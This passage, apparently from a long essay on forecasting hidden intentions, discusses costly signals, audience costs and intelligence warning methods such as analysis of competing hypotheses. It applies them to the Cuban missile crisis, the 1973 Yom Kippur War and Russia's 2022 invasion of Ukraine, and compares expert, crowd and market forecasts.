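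The experiments are less useful for ranking the mechanisms. When the cost is zero, all four versions describe the same costless threat, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. This 1.34-point gap presumably reflects the wording. For every mechanism except reducible costs, it is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10. The reducible-cost version was also unusually favourable, because X recovered the entire cost if it carried out the threat. The ratings measure what people believe, which may differ from how often actors who incur such costs carry out their threats.

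### Signals and indices

A government planning a surprise attack does not want to convince anyone of its resolve, so it may not signal that resolve. Forecasters must then look for evidence that the government cannot easily hide or fake, which the political scientist Robert Jervis called indices in 1970. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, Jervis defined indices as behaviour or traits too demanding to fake or too much a part of what the actor is, and contrasted them with signals made "on the cheap".

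Spence borrowed the terms "signal" and "index" from Jervis but defined them differently. For Spence, an index is an observable characteristic that a job applicant cannot change at will, such as age, and a signal is one that the applicant can change, such as education. A large mobilisation is a signal in Spence's sense, because the government chooses to carry it out, but it is an index in Jervis's sense if a government that was bluffing could not carry it out.

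Indices can sometimes be manipulated, a problem that Jervis also examined. A general's telephone calls are a good index of the army's plans only until the general learns that the enemy is listening and can stage a misleading call. Fixed characteristics such as geography are much harder to fake, but less useful for predicting when an actor will move. Bordering a weaker neighbour may help explain why a country is more likely to invade than an island is, but the country's geography does not change in the month it invades.

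### Why reassurance is harder than threat

A government that wants concessions tries to look more willing to fight than it is, while a hostile government that wants to be left alone tries to look peaceful. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that peaceful governments generally have a harder time proving they are peaceful than resolved governments have proving they will fight.

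A hostile government that is growing stronger may gain a great deal by behaving well for now, because other countries will trade with it instead of trying to contain it. Suppose that winning their trust is worth 10 to a hostile government and 4 to a peaceful one. If a conciliatory gesture meant giving up something worth 6 to either government, only the hostile one would gain by making it. To reassure anyone, the peaceful government needs a gesture that requires a hostile government to give up more than a peaceful one would.

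Giving up offensive weapons might show that a government is peaceful, since a hostile government would lose its chance of conquest. If being seen as peaceful is worth 4, and a hostile government would lose 12 by giving up the weapons while a peaceful one would lose 3, only the peaceful government will do it. But both may also need the weapons for protection against a third country. If that need adds 2 to each government's loss, the peaceful government would lose 5 to gain 4. Both governments will then keep their weapons, and observers will learn nothing about either one's intent from that choice.

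Yoder applies the argument to US views of China in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with many American-led institutions, but some observers pointed out that even a China with hostile long-term aims would have cooperated, because doing so helped its economy grow and kept the United States from trying to contain it. Uncooperative behaviour can be ambiguous too. In the late nineteenth century, British leaders struggled to tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was happy to let Britain maintain one.

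Growing power makes a state's threats more credible, even as it makes its promises of restraint less so. A rising state that is willing to fight now will probably be even more willing when it is stronger. Leaders can also commit themselves more easily to a threat than to a promise of restraint. Voters who distrust a rival may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but are less likely to punish one who breaks a promise to be conciliatory.

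Even a large conciliatory gesture may fail to convince. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Participants saw mobilising a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. The paper attributes this to a negativity bias, though some of the scepticism may be reasonable, since a hostile state has more reason to fake goodwill than a peaceful one has to fake aggression.

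Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. In most models, the most aggressive states try to take what they want immediately instead of hiding their aims, so good behaviour is at least some evidence against extreme hostility. Yoder's comparison also relies on the kinds of signal that other scholars have identified, and he acknowledges that how often states use each kind is an empirical question.

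### Do observers read signals correctly?

A costly signal may be informative and still fail to influence the opponent. Quek summarises experiments from *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), in which players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But players who received these signals were no more likely to give way than players who received none. Leaders may also neglect such signals. Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests affect which indicators observers find credible.

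People can also put too much trust in an effortful signal. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that participants more often trusted promises that had taken more effort to make, though the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, the recipients did not say they expected promises that took more effort to be more reliable.

To avoid both mistakes, a forecaster needs to know how much the actor loses by sending a signal, which is often private information too. A leader who controls the press may lose little by breaking a public pledge, as may a government that moves troops for a military exercise it had already planned. In the example above, a signal proves resolve if the actor loses 6 by sending it, but proves nothing if the loss is 3. A forecaster who thinks both losses are equally likely should expect a resolved actor to send the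 signal for certain and a bluffer to send it half the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, and the signal raises the forecast from 20 to 33 percent.

Audience costs are particularly hard to observe. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. In the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev does not seem to have thought much about the political damage Kennedy would suffer at home for backing down. Defenders of the theory reply that opponents may concede before a crisis begins if they expect a leader to suffer badly at home for retreating, so the cases in which audience costs mattered most may be missing from lists of crises.

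Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, avoided this selection problem with an experiment. In October 2025, they asked 1,404 people in the United States to imagine a foreign country in dispute with Washington over an American military base. In one version, the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then backed down. In the other, the leader made no threat. The share of participants who thought the leader's own citizens would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was 27 points for a democracy and 30 for a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. Threats also raised the perceived likelihood of an attack, by 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship.

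The experiment shows that members of the public can recognise another leader's audience costs when asked about them. It does not show that a leader like Khrushchev would think of them during a crisis. It also does not show that audience costs made the threats credible, since people might have believed the threats because they expected the leader to protect the country's international reputation. The result does not support the common view that threats from democracies are more credible because their leaders answer to voters.

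Real leaders sometimes bluff, so a forecaster should not treat even a costly signal as proof that a leader will fight. In the equilibria of Fearon's 1997 model, a leader who sends such a signal always fights if challenged. Fearon listed this mismatch with real behavior as a puzzle.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that if private information causes wars, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Two governments that could read each other's intentions would usually find a settlement, so the crises that end in war tend to be those with unclear visible signals. This is discouraging for forecasters who see only what the opponent sees. They can expect to do better if they have information the opponent lacks, or if the opponent ignores informative signals, as the players in Quek's earlier experiments did.

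## How intelligence analysts infer intent from preparations

Even a government that sends no signals has to supply its troops, move them into position and give the order before it can attack. Intelligence services watch for such steps in a method they call indications and warning. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes the method in detail. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, wrote the original version in the early 1970s as a classified textbook.

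### From a list of steps to a probability

Analysts begin by listing the steps an actor must or probably will take before it acts. In about 1948, US agencies began drawing up such lists for a Soviet attack. Analysts draw the items from general military logic, the opponent's doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. The items need to be specific, so a good list may break "mobilisation of manpower" into a dozen or more separate actions. Even before a major war, a country may take only a small fraction of the listed steps, and outsiders will see fewer still.

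The analysts then rank the steps by how little sense each would make if no attack were coming. Grabo's test is how often a step has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without war. The figures in this table are invented to show how the ranking works.

| Step | Seen before attacks | Seen in other crises | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile propaganda | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |
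| Troops move to the border | 90% | 45% | 2 | 18% |
| Army keeps reservists past the peacetime legal limit | 90% | 5% | 18 | 67% |

Analysts seldom know how often a preparatory step occurs in other crises, so they must rely on judgment, which varies from person to person. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a group of military officers who held strong and conflicting views about what would clearly signal war.

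Grabo trusts expensive steps because a government that only wants to bluff can usually do so more cheaply than by calling up half a million reservists. But if only a full mobilisation will convince the opponent, a bluffer has to mobilise too, and mobilisation no longer distinguishes a bluffer from an attacker. Steps that the opponent is not supposed to see can be better evidence. An attacker may need to keep reservists in uniform secretly, while a bluffer gains nothing from doing so unless the opponent finds out.

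Analysts watching for the listed steps have to distinguish a step that has not happened from one they had little chance of seeing. Suppose nobody has reported reservists staying past the legal limit. If observers would detect this nine times in ten, the absence of reports lowers the forecast from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If they would detect it only two times in ten, the forecast falls to about 8 percent. Grabo therefore told analysts to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence.

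To update the forecast, Grabo recommends keeping a chronology that lists each event under the date it happened, even if the report arrived weeks later. Several odd events that began on the same day may come from a single decision. Grouping events by date also guards against counting evidence twice, since one order to mobilise can produce a dozen items on a checklist. Grabo warns that merely ticking off items "has never produced warning".

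### How far an actor can hide its preparations

A plan is more likely to leak when more people know about it. If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, a secret shared by 100 people will leak about 10 percent of the time, and one shared by 1,000 people about 63 percent. Five states had to plan the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia together, and many people in those states knew roughly what was coming.

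Soldiers can prepare for an attack without knowing it. Egypt disguised its preparations for war in October 1973 as an exercise. Israel later questioned 281 captured Egyptian officers, and The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur* reports that only 18 had known about the attack two days beforehand and another seven found out the day before. In 1962, the Soviet Union assembled thousands of troops and whole missile regiments for Cuba without a rumour reaching the West. According to Grabo, American analysts realised that something unusual was happening only because the force had to travel by ship.

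Evidence does not always accumulate as an attack approaches. Grabo points out in *Strategic Warning* that the most visible work, moving large forces and their supplies, often finishes weeks before the attack. The last steps, such as issuing ammunition and final orders, are easier to hide. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May. In 1945, Japanese intelligence correctly judged that the Soviet Union would be ready to attack in Manchuria at any time after 1 August, but the Japanese army there had no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8 August.

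### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The same preparations can fit several explanations, and an analyst who already favours one may notice only that they fit it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, to counter it. The analyst goes through these steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis.
2. List the evidence, including expected things that have not happened.
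3. Draw a matrix and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Set aside items that fit all the hypotheses equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses by how much evidence counts against them, with the least contradicted first.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that could be mistaken or planted.
7. Report the chance of each hypothesis and name future events that would change the ranking.

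Here is a small matrix for a troop build-up. Each percentage is the assumed chance of seeing that item if the hypothesis is true. ACH does not require these percentages.

| Evidence | Invasion | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops mass at the border | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) |
| Units receive live ammunition | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (50%) | Inconsistent (10%) |
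| No call-up of reserves | Inconsistent (20%) | Consistent (60%) | Consistent (90%) |
| Items against the hypothesis | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) ranks a bluff first because none of the evidence counts against it. But suppose that 80 percent of past build-ups were exercises, 15 percent were bluffs and 5 percent led to invasions. If the items of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule puts the probability of an exercise at 57 percent, a bluff at 36 percent and an invasion at 7 percent. The results differ because the ACH matrix leaves out base rates and treats evidence that has a 50 percent chance of appearing under a hypothesis the same as evidence that has a 90 percent chance. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) likewise note in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable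 than others.

Official handbooks in the United States and Britain recommended analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) before researchers had tested it much. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability task to analysts from the same cohort, some of whom had recently trained in ACH and used it on the task, while the others were untrained. The ACH group's probabilities were marginally less accurate. They were also less coherent, meaning that they strayed further from rules such as the requirement that probabilities add up to 100 percent. By contrast, when the researchers made each analyst's probabilities coherent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent.

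Dhami and colleagues examined how the 50 analysts in the same experiment used the information, and found that those using ACH were less likely to take account of relevant base rates. Since the two papers share participants, they count as one test. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, ran a separate experiment with evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to what real analysts receive, and again found no advantage for ACH. In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias either.

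These results give little reason to expect ACH to improve analysts' probability estimates. It may still help them think of a possibility they would otherwise have missed, but an experiment that supplies the hypotheses cannot test this.

### Cuba, 1962

The American intelligence estimate on Cuba of 19 September 1962 considered the correct hypothesis, that the Soviet Union might put medium-range missiles there. It said the missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that sending them would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date.

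The analysts knew that Soviet arms deliveries had accelerated and were strengthening Cuba's air and coastal defences. This fitted a plan to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. Beyond that evidence, they relied on Soviet behaviour in earlier crises, which had been cautious. They also assumed that Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba and would expect a forceful response to missiles there.

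Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, calls this mirror-imaging, which means assuming that another actor sees and weighs a situation as the analyst does. In Smith's view, the analysts had in effect imagined the Soviet leader as "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". Khrushchev was afraid of losing Cuba to an American invasion, and saw that danger as a reason to send missiles, which he calculated would prevent an invasion once they were operational. The analysts had assumed that the danger of American intervention was a reason for him to keep missiles out of Cuba.

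The analysts also had to discount much of the evidence. Observers in Cuba sent more than a thousand reports in the six months before the photographs of 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could have indicated strategic missiles. Kent thought at most three of these should have stood out, and none of the three had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had repeatedly proved ground observers wrong. An analyst who had seen many false reports of missiles had good reason to give the next one a likelihood ratio close to 1.

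John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had told officials on 10 August that he expected the Soviet Union to risk installing missiles. He was right, although one correct forecast is weak evidence that his reasoning was better. Kent maintained that his own office had misjudged the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". The estimate might have been more useful if it had stated its assumption about how Moscow expected Washington to react, so that readers could question that assumption.

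### Israel, 1973

Israel had much more evidence before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, blamed military intelligence for holding rigidly to "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) adds that military intelligence believed Egypt was waiting for Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes deep inside its territory.

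Shalom (2024) recounts that in April of that year Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told the government that Egypt knew it was militarily inferior and was very unlikely to open fire in May. No attack came that month, but this was only weak support for the conception, because one would also expect a quiet May if Egypt intended to attack later.

By October, the Egyptian and Syrian deployments at the front were larger than ever. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* describes how a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command gave his superior documents about Egypt's war preparations on 1 and 3 October. Military intelligence explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of previous years. On 5 October it still considered the probability of war low, or even "lower than low". At about 4:30 the next morning, Zeira reported that war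 would begin at 18:00, but it began at about 14:00.

Israeli analysts correctly judged that Egypt could not defeat Israel, but they wrongly assumed that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would go to war only if he expected to win. Sadat judged correctly that even a military failure could achieve his political aims. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), American analysts wrote in May 1973 that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". In late September they received a detailed Syrian plan for an assault on the Golan Heights, but an American memorandum of 4 October still called major hostilities unlikely. Sadat had threatened war many times before, and the Americans trusted Israel to know whether it was in danger.

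Understanding the actor's reasoning was therefore not enough. Grabo suggests asking five questions about a possible attack: are the leaders committed to the goal, could force achieve it, do they have the military capability, have other options run out, and is the risk tolerable? For Czechoslovakia in 1968, she answers yes to all five. For Egypt in 1973, most analysts would have said no to the questions about capability and risk, and for Cuba in 1962 the risk looked extremely high. Analysts using the checklist would have repeated both mistakes unless they had answered as Sadat or Khrushchev would have.

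Some writers think the commission was too harsh about the conception. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that it was a flexible working assumption of the kind everyone needs. That may fairly describe how it began, but the commission found it had become obsolete by the time of the war. Amos Gilboa, in the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, recommends choosing one possibility while continuing to examine the others as new information arrives.

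### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Leaders do not necessarily infer intent from the same evidence as their intelligence services. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. It compares three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. The first is that they look at costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, and the second is that they look at changes in military strength. The third, which Yarhi-Milo calls the selective attention thesis, is that what they notice depends on their expectations and on the organisation they work for.

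The documents strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two explanations. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, especially impressions from meeting their counterparts, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military inventory, which they had spent years learning to count.

Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of long-term political aims, so the findings may not apply to forecasts of an attack next week. She also did not examine whether leaders or intelligence services were more often right. But a habit of inferring intent from weapons could lead to mistakes like Israel's in 1973, when analysts treated Egypt's lack of suitable aircraft as evidence that it would not attack.

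### Are such failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence of intent is usually ambiguous, and a reform that prevents one mistake tends to encourage another. If analysts issue warnings on weaker evidence, for example, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and their readers will then take warnings less seriously.

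Other cases show that warning can work. Before 1 June 1967, American intelligence reported that Israel was ready to attack its Arab neighbours with little or no warning and would succeed. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walton (2022), in *Can Intelligence Tell How Far Putin Will Go?*, finds that accurate warnings in the Cold War almost always combined human and technical sources. US agencies also warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine before it began. Betts's argument does not rule out such successes.

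It is hard to establish how often warning succeeds, partly because people disagree about what counts as success. Grabo recalls hearing that analysts had correctly forecast North Korea's attack on the South in 1950, but also writes that official US intelligence publications had not expected it. The Japanese forecast of 1945 correctly predicted the attack but not its date. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against simply dividing warnings into successes and failures. Counting every correct forecast would not help much, because Grabo estimates that things are "pretty normal" about 95 percent of the time, so a forecast that nothing unusual will happen would usually be correct.

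False alarms make later warnings less credible, even when the source is good. Colonel Hans Oster, a senior German intelligence officer, told the Dutch about nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking them in 1939 and 1940. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times, and when Oster gave the final date a week ahead, the Dutch did not put their forces on alert. Such delays are common. Grabo cites a study of 162 planned attacks in which about 44 percent took place late. A forecaster who trusts a source less each time a predicted date passes without an attack may be blaming the source for the attacker's change of plan.

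Responding to an alarm also has a direct cost. Suppose mobilising costs a country 1 unit, and an attack would do 20 units more damage if the country had not mobilised. It should mobilise whenever the probability of attack is above 5 percent. If it mobilises ten times at a probability of 10 percent, it should expect nine false alarms, and it will have been right to mobilise each time. After several false alarms, though, leaders may stop listening to warnings. Kent feared this and opposed estimates that always assumed the worst.

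An estimate of "low probability" was therefore not enough reason by itself to leave Israel's reserves at home in October 1973. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits David Elazar, the chief of staff, with managing this risk on 5 October by putting the regular army on high alert and reinforcing the front. The Agranat Commission thought he should also have recommended an extensive call-up of reserves that morning, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear.

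## Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine: who foresaw it and who did not

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after months of massing more than 100,000 troops near the border. During the build-up, intelligence services, academics, forecasting websites and ordinary people all judged whether Vladimir Putin would order an attack. They had much of the same evidence, because commercial satellites photographed the troops and people posted videos of them online. This makes the case close to a natural experiment in judging a hidden choice, though an imperfect one, because the American and British services also had secret sources.

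### What American and British intelligence had

US officials later said that their agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. By October 2021 they had detailed intelligence pointing to a major attack, and they believed the Russians expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours. In December, US officials counted 70,000 troops near the border and warned that Russia could have 175,000 there for an offensive early in 2022. British officials noticed that important units and big stocks of ammunition had stayed in Belarus after a large exercise. Russia later moved medical supplies, including blood, to the border. In January, the US government announced that Russian intelligence was recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to run the country under an occupying force.

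Stockpiling blood and recruiting a replacement government distinguish an invader from a bluffer better than troop numbers do, because blood keeps for only a few weeks and a bluffer gains little by secretly recruiting for a government it will never install. However, a bluffer who expects to be watched may prepare thoroughly, and armies plan for many wars they never fight. Robert de Neufville, who forecasts for the company Good Judgment, said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2022) that anyone staging a bluff would want to take the same steps, but that "it was a really good bluff if that's what it was".

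The services lacked proof that Putin had made a final decision. In December, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Putin had not yet made one, and American officials still mostly held that view in January. President Biden did not say he was "convinced" that Putin had decided until 18 February. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russian forces would be ready from the second half of February, after which "only a political decision is required". The order surprised even some members of the Russian government and armed forces, so a well-placed spy in either might not have known about it beforehand.

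The warnings also included wrong dates. Officials thought Russia would probably invade on 20 January, and Biden told allies it could invade on 16 February. As with the warnings to the Dutch in 1940, a missed date was only weak evidence that no attack was coming, but it gave doubters a reason to discount the next warning.

### How Paris, Berlin and Kyiv read the build-up

French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely and did not dispute its size. It thought any attack would wait for better weather, and that Russia had other options. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, later explained that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have "a monstrous cost". The services changed their minds the evening before the attack, after receiving intelligence from allies.

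In late January, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, said that Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to. Shortly before the invasion, he reportedly told the CIA director that Russia would not invade. He was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began.

Ukraine's leaders also doubted the American warnings. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January that talk of an invasion was causing panic in the markets, and he later said he had feared that people would flee. He had good reason to sound calm whatever he believed, so his public statements were weak evidence of his views. But an intelligence adviser close to him later described a genuine belief that Putin was bluffing. Ukrainian commanders expected any fighting to centre on the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed separatists had fought since 2014. They thought the Russian troops north of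 Kyiv were a diversion and the ground there was unsuitable for an offensive. When the invasion began, Russian forces in that area outnumbered Ukrainian forces 12 to 1.

The doubters had in effect asked why Putin would invade, and found no benefit that would justify the losses. An analyst can also take the preparations at face value and look for something that would stop him. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute reasoned more this way. Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence* summarised his argument in late January. Lee thought Moscow had come to see Ukraine as permanently hostile and increasingly well armed, and might expect to lose less by fighting now than later. Threatening Ukraine with a build-up the previous spring had not changed its course, and smaller operations probably would not either.

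Asking "Why would he?" puts the burden of proof on those who expect an invasion, while "Why wouldn't he?" shifts it to those who doubt one. The first question leads to mistakes when observers do not know what the actor wants or believes, as in Cuba in 1962 and Israel in 1973. The second would have led many observers to expect an invasion of Poland in 1980, when Soviet troops were also in position. In 2022, asking "Why wouldn't he?" led to the right forecast, but the Americans had better reasons for asking it because they had seen some of Russia's plans. Observers disagreed partly because they judged the evidence differently and partly because some had access to more of it, and the outcome does not show how much each contributed.

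### Forecasts based on expected costs

Many analysts outside government reasoned as the French did. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviewed prominent forecasts, mostly in English, from late 2021 until the invasion. They found that most analysts called a full-scale invasion improbable, many on the grounds that it would bring sanctions, isolation, casualties and trouble controlling a hostile population, and that these would weaken Putin's hold on power.

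The analysts were right about the harm an invasion would do to Russia and that Moscow had plenty of information pointing to it. According to Driedger and Polianskii, the analysts underestimated Moscow's risk acceptance and its misplaced certainty. Risk acceptance is a willingness to gamble when a safer option is worth as much on average. Driedger's earlier research found that Russia had accepted increasing risks in Georgia in 2008, in Crimea and eastern Ukraine from 2014, and finally in Ukraine as a whole. Misplaced certainty is the belief that a course of action is more predictable and less risky than it is.

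An analyst can be right about the value of every outcome and the true odds, and still predict the wrong decision if the leader misjudges those odds. Suppose a quick victory is worth 100 to a leader, a long war is worth −200, and not attacking is worth 0. A leader who only cares about the average result should attack if the chance of a quick victory is above two-thirds. An analyst who correctly puts that chance at 30 percent calculates an average of −110 and predicts peace. If the leader mistakenly puts it at 80 percent, the average is +40 and the leader attacks. At 60 percent the average is −20, so the leader would attack only if willing to take some risk.

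Much evidence suggests that Putin misjudged how the West would respond. The sanctions that followed Russia's attack in 2014 had largely spared oil and gas. A year later, work began on Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline to Germany, and German leaders did not publicly threaten to cancel it during the build-up to the 2022 invasion. The heads of American intelligence, drawing partly on conversations with Putin, have said he doubted the West would respond forcefully because energy prices were high and politics in France and Germany were changing. After the invasion, Western governments froze much of Russia's foreign reserves, which Moscow had not moved to safety. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said nobody could have predicted such sanctions.

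A warning sign can fail to appear before a war when a government does not expect the consequences that an analyst expects. Russia's failure to move its reserves out of reach before the 2022 invasion was compatible with a leader who planned to invade but did not expect severe sanctions. An analyst could reasonably have taken comfort from this inaction, but only by assuming that the government expected to lose the money if it went to war.

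Driedger and Polianskii argue that little evidence of Putin's willingness to take risks or his misplaced certainty was available in advance, while evidence of the likely costs was abundant. Earlier Russian assassinations abroad and election interference could have reflected either recklessness or accurate calculation. Driedger and Polianskii therefore do not conclude that weighing costs and benefits is a bad way to forecast. They had themselves thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, for much the same reasons as the experts they reviewed.

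They also found that the more successful forecasts considered several causes and stated their assumptions. Henry Hale, a specialist in Russian public opinion, argued that the domestic consequences might deter Putin, but only if "Putin understands all this, as one hopes he does". The caveat was useful because it showed which belief his forecast depended on. But the general finding is weak, because the study did not score the forecasts numerically, and when an event that most people considered unlikely happens, the more cautious forecasters will look better however they reasoned.

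### Three readings of Russia's record

Other analysts started from Russia's past behaviour, and disagreed as much as those who started from its interests. Russia Matters compared three such analyses. A RAND Corporation report, finished before the winter build-up, examined 25 Russian interventions since 1991. Russia Matters thought the report's findings pointed towards an invasion, because Moscow saw its position in a neighbouring country worsening. However, a list of interventions alone cannot show how often such conditions arose without leading to an intervention.

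Simon Saradzhyan counted decisions not to intervene as well as interventions. He found seven occasions on which Putin had probably considered sending troops abroad, and Putin sent them on three (43 percent). Saradzhyan concluded that Putin intervened only when three conditions were met: an acute threat, a reasonable hope of success and no remaining non-military options. In November 2021 he judged that non-military options remained, so he forecast that Russia would not launch a large invasion yet. By late January, Washington had rejected two of Moscow's three main security demands, so someone applying the same conditions then might have made a different forecast. But Saradzhyan chose the three conditions from seven candidates, which can form 35 sets of three, and some sets could fit seven cases by chance.

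Eugene Chausovsky of the Newlines Institute listed five conditions for a Russian intervention, including local support and low political and economic costs. In late December 2021 he thought an invasion unlikely, because Russia had little support in most of Ukraine and Western aid had raised the costs. He described Russia's use of force under Putin as "rather conservative and risk-averse". This description was a defensible summary of the earlier cases, but his forecast assumed that Putin would see the costs as Chausovsky did and tolerate no more risk than before.

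### What scholars and the public expected

Most of the published forecasts were that Russia would not invade, but a survey of academics gave the opposite impression. *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022) describes a poll of international relations scholars at US universities between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022. Of the 378 who answered the question on Russia, 56 percent said Russia would use force within a year, 20 percent said it would not, and 24 percent did not know.

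The survey question was whether Russia would attack Ukrainian troops, or any part of Ukraine where its forces were not already active. A raid on a single Ukrainian position would have counted. *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that many people were then predicting some limited action, and that the survey did not cover a full-scale invasion. The 56 percent therefore cannot be read as the share who foresaw what happened. Scholars who answer a survey may also differ from analysts who publish their forecasts.

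Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues (2022), in *Poll*, broke down the answers received by 27 January. Among specialists in international security, 62 percent expected Russia to use force, compared with 51 percent of other scholars. Specialists in Russia or eastern Europe (60 percent) hardly differed from the rest (58 percent). The answers changed little over the six weeks, although negotiations took place and more troops arrived. This suggests that many scholars were relying on a settled view of Russia instead of following the daily news.

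In the survey, another 341 respondents answered the same kind of question about China and Taiwan. Only 11 percent expected China to use force within a year, and it did not. American scholars were therefore not simply predicting war wherever they were asked about it.

A survey of more than 5,500 people in seven European Union countries, conducted in the last ten days of January 2022, found that majorities in six expected Russia to invade Ukraine that year (Euronews, 2022). France and Germany were both among the seven, so the public in at least one of them was more alarmed than its own intelligence service. Respondents may have been influenced more by headlines than by insight, and they did not have to give probabilities.

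### Crowds and markets

Forecasting sites did ask for probabilities, so their forecasts can be dated and scored. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by volunteers. Its main question, *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021), opened on 11 December and attracted 1,157 forecasters. After the invasion, Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) listed the crowd's forecasts from five dates. Clay Graubard, a forecaster and graduate student who followed the crisis closely, gave 80,000 Hours his own figures in April 2022.

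| Date | Metaculus crowd | Graubard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | |
| 1 January | | 62% |
| 18 January | 52% | |
| Start of February | | 88% |
| 12 February | 65% | Over 90% |
| 19 February | 75% | |
| 20–21 February | | 99% |
| 22 February | 89% | |

The crowd's forecast rose unevenly, falling to 44 percent on 31 January. If it otherwise moved smoothly between the listed dates, its average Brier score up to the invasion was about 0.25, the same as a constant forecast of 50 percent. Even so, its 35 percent forecast in December may have been reasonable if Putin was still undecided then. By mid-January the crowd thought an invasion more likely than not, while the opposite view still appeared in many published analyses.

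Two of the betting markets were less confident. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the probability was 36 percent on 14 February and barely reached 50 percent before the invasion. Insight Prediction handled nearly $400,000 in real-money bets on the question, but its probability was only 78 percent on the eve of the invasion. The blog post *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reports an explanation from Insight Prediction's founder, Douglas Campbell, that a single trader had bought the vast majority of the "No" shares. Other traders could have profited by betting against this person until the price rose, but too few did, so one trader was able to hold the price down even with that much money in the market.

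INFER, a US forecasting programme now run by RAND, asked a stricter question. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) required at least 50,000 uniformed Russian troops to enter Ukraine, not counting Crimea. The question closed on 28 February, four days after the invasion began, so its final crowd forecast of 88.5 percent is not evidence of foresight, although it is close to Metaculus's last figure. Some of the 174 forecasters had presumably not updated their answers.

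Good Judgment, which employs forecasters with unusually strong records, seems to have given an invasion lower odds than Metaculus did, though differences in wording and deadline may explain some of the gap. For example, someone who sees a 60 percent chance of an invasion this year, three-quarters of it before April, should answer 60 percent to a question that ends in December and 45 percent to one that ends in March.

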